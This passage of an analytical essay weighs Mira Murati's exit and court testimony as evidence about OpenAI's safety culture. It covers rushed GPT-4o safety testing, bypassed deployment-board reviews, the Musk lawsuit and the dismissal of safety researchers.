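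Murati's only sentence about safety described an achievement, but she may have been no happier than Leike with how OpenAI handled safety and chosen not to say so.

### Why a polite letter proves little

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for some was most of their wealth.

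Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the threat to people's equity, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Later that month, OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and told former employees that it would not enforce their earlier non-disparagement promises unless those promises were mutual.

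So by September, Murati probably did not face the old threat. But a senior executive negotiating her exit might well agree to a mutual promise, and her terms are not public. Confidentiality clauses also remained. The current and former employees who spoke to Kahn and colleagues in the week after her statement asked for anonymity because they feared breaking such clauses.

These agreements did not silence everyone, since Leike posted his criticism before OpenAI changed its policy. Still, they may have given Murati a legal reason to be polite as well as the ordinary ones, so her courtesy is weak evidence of either a good or a bad safety culture.

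### Was her claim about safety research true?

Murati wrote that OpenAI brought safety research "into practical applications". Two days later, the Wall Street Journal published a less favorable account. Employees described rushed launches and inadequate safety testing, according to the summary in Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart*. Kahn and colleagues then confirmed parts of the report with their own sources.

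The main example was GPT-4o, the model Murati had presented in May. OpenAI wanted to launch it on 13 May, the day before Google's developer conference. One source said staff had only nine days for the safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish. The safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them over the commercial teams' objections, but this time she said the date could not change. The teams had not finished or verified all their tests by the launch, though their preliminary view was that the model was safe.

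A researcher later found that GPT-4o might be a "high" risk for persuasion, meaning its ability to change people's beliefs or get them to act. OpenAI had said it would not release a model with a high risk in any category. The company had rated GPT-4o "medium". Its published assessment called the persuasion score "borderline medium" and scored the other three categories low. OpenAI told the reporters that the later result came from a flaw in the test, and that it had followed "a deliberate and empirical safety process".

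OpenAI had already faced similar criticism in July, when the Washington Post reported that it had squeezed the tests into about a week. According to The Decoder, a spokeswoman replied that the company "didn't cut corners", though it recognised that the launch had been stressful. An unnamed member of the testing team said that they had completed all the tests on a compressed timeline, but that this was "just not the best way to do it". Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said more broadly in a report carried by the Sun Journal that there were "no meaningful assurances" that companies faithfully followed their own safety policies.

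Murati's claim is defensible if it means that OpenAI was by then testing its products for specific dangers. For example, the company examined whether GPT-4o could imitate someone's voice without permission, and it held back the voice feature for months while tests continued. But a safety team also needs the power to delay a launch, and OpenAI's team lacked it in May 2024, when Murati turned down its request for a delay.

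The sources also said that some staff considered o1 too inconsistent and not safe enough to release. One source said that Altman wanted a quick launch to impress investors and that the post-training team was still refining the model weeks after the preview came out. Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, said that OpenAI had evaluated o1 rigorously and released it safely.

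### What Murati said under oath

On 6 May 2026, jurors in Oakland, California, watched a video of Murati's deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Musk claimed that they had betrayed the nonprofit's mission. Peters (2026) reported the testimony for The Verge in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*.

Murati said Altman had told her the legal department had decided that one of OpenAI's GPT models did not need to go through the deployment safety board, the internal body that reviewed new models before release. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that what he and Altman were saying was "not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

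This is the best evidence she has given about OpenAI's safety culture, because it is specific, she gave it under oath, and she acted on her doubts at the time. But the jury heard her understanding of what two other people had told her, and Altman may have misunderstood a lawyer rather than lied. Even if he did misunderstand, one wrong statement from the chief executive could have caused the company's main check on new models to fail. The check worked because Murati was senior enough to ask the lawyer herself and insist on a review.

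The board had missed at least one other release. Microsoft had used a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the deployment safety board reviewed it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, this was one of the red flags that led the nonprofit's directors to fire Altman in November 2023.

Murati also gave some very short answers, which Dupré (2026) collected in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Asked whether she had found Altman candid and truthful by the autumn of 2023, she said, "Not always." She answered "yes" when lawyers asked whether he had undermined her as chief technology officer, and again when they asked whether he had pitted executives against one another.

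Bensinger and Babu (2026) reported for Reuters that Murati accused Altman of "creating chaos" by telling different people opposite things. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) named Musk instead, almost certainly by mistake. A Business Insider report excerpted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes her as saying "it is about Sam creating chaos". Musk also left OpenAI's board in 2018, the year she joined, so she would have had little chance to watch him manage anyone.

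### The complaints of 2022

Murati's criticism of Altman was by then several years old. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, also written for The Verge (Field, 2026), describes a list of complaints that Murati had apparently given directly to Altman. The list was dated 30 September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out.

Murati wrote that "constant panic" about projects, people and goals caused "chaos and churn". OpenAI talked about focus but tried to do everything quickly because priorities kept changing. Altman would tell her that some team was failing while also saying that he did not know what was going on and might be wrong. He also took his concerns to other people first. "I don't want to find out from others," she wrote, and she asked him to come to her and set up in-depth reviews until he understood the situation.

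One complaint concerned the company's top goal, $100 million in revenue. By her account, Altman thought it did not matter how they reached it. She was worried about users rather than safety, and wrote that doing what users wanted was "not in the DNA of OpenAI". The published complaints describe a badly run company and do not mention a dangerous model.

### How far the testimony supports a safety reading

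Murati said in the deposition that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related". She said she had "an incredibly hard job" in a complex organisation, and wanted him to lead with clarity and let her do it. According to the Business Insider report, she said outright that her issue with him was not safety.

Her disclaimer deserves some weight. By 2026 she ran a competitor that would benefit if customers and researchers thought OpenAI was careless, so she had little obvious reason to play down a safety problem there. She also did not cite the deployment safety board episode as her reason for leaving. In 2024 her spokesperson told Kahn and colleagues that neither the rush to release models nor management problems played any role in her decision.

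Still, management and safety are hard to separate in this case. In most companies, a chief executive who tells people different things causes wasted work and resentment. At OpenAI, it could also mean that a model skipped its review. Even if Murati's complaint was about management, it may also reveal a weakness in how OpenAI handled risk. That is an inference from her testimony that she did not make herself.

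### Her part in the November 2023 removal

Murati's conduct in November 2023 also makes her exit harder to interpret. According to some accounts reported by Field, she more or less started the internal discussion about Altman and passed screenshots and other material to Sutskever, who put his concerns to the directors in a 52-page memo. Helen Toner, one of those directors, testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had added significantly to the board's own.

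The board told Murati about its decision to remove Altman 12 hours before announcing it, and some of his supporters thought she should have warned him. Once he was out, she worked to bring him back. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages in 14 hours while the board debated his return. When he asked at about 2:30 a.m. whether things looked good or bad, she replied, "Directionally very bad." She was the first to sign the staff letter threatening to quit. According to Bensinger and Babu, she testified that she wanted Altman to continue as chief executive, and that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

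In testimony quoted by Field, Toner said Murati was "remarkably passive" after the dismissal and seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her own conversations with the board had mattered. Toner thought Murati had been checking the wind before she took a side and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati had wanted the directors to legitimise their decision, Toner said, but did not see that her own support could do so.

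Murati gave her side in a Bloomberg interview in June 2026. The News International's *Former OpenAI CTO returns after 18 months with warning for AI industry* (2026) described her in the interview as "characteristically careful". 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview, says she thought OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly. She said that it had looked chaotic from outside, but that she knew at every point she had to provide stability and bring the team back together.

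That reasonably answers the charge of passivity, but not Toner's other point, that Murati kept her staff uninformed. Toner lost her board seat over the affair and has reason to blame someone else for its failure. But most of the employees who signed the letter probably did not know that Murati, its first signatory, had helped make the case against Altman, and they could not weigh concerns she had not shared with them.

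### Altman's response and the end of the case

Altman took the stand on 12 May. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, began by asking whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman replied, according to Bloomberg. When Molo said that people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman answered, "I have heard people say that." Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that he also defended OpenAI's direction, arguing that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI.

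OpenAI's main answer was that Musk was trying to damage a competitor. He had founded xAI, which makes the Grok models. He was asking for up to $150 billion to go to OpenAI's nonprofit, for the removal of Altman and Greg Brockman, and for an end to the for-profit company. Some witnesses against OpenAI had ties to him. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT had been released without any communication with the board. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) noted that she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. OpenAI's lawyers also got another witness, former employee Rosie Campbell, to say that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

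Musk's motives are a good reason to be careful about his case, but they do not make Murati's testimony false. She was not his ally, and her list of complaints dates from long before he sued.

No court has decided whether Altman misled Murati about the safety review. On 18 May, the nine-member advisory jury in Musk's lawsuit took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) pointed out that the jury therefore did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had abandoned OpenAI's mission. Musk's side said it would appeal.

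### Why counting exits misleads

The Wall Street Journal counted more than 20 researchers and executives who had left OpenAI in 2024 by the time Murati resigned. Kahn and colleagues wrote that nearly half of the company's safety researchers had left in the previous six months. The second figure is more worrying because it concerns the people whose job was to look for danger, though neither figure shows why anyone left.

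Lilian Weng's case shows how misleading it can be to count departures. Weng, a vice president in charge of safety research, left in November 2024, soon after Murati and Brundage. At the time her exit looked like another loss for safety at OpenAI, though she wrote only that she was ready for a reset and something new. She then co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Murati, and returned to OpenAI in July 2026. It would be odd to count her departure as a protest like Leike's, and her return does not prove that OpenAI had become safer.

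John Schulman's departure is also hard to interpret. He left for Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on safety research, but he said explicitly that he was not leaving for lack of support at OpenAI. People have also moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, including Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired as head of preparedness in February 2026. Departing employees' statements, and whether they were free to speak, are better evidence about safety culture than the number of departures.

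### The dispute in 2026

OpenAI's more recent record is mixed. In September 2026, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell short in alignment tests. An organisation with a good safety culture should be willing to do this. In May 2024, by contrast, OpenAI's safety teams could not get a few more days to test GPT-4o.

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, while the three said it had punished them for being outspoken about safety. They also warned that their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI responded to that claim in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers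 over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

According to the Associated Press, Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".
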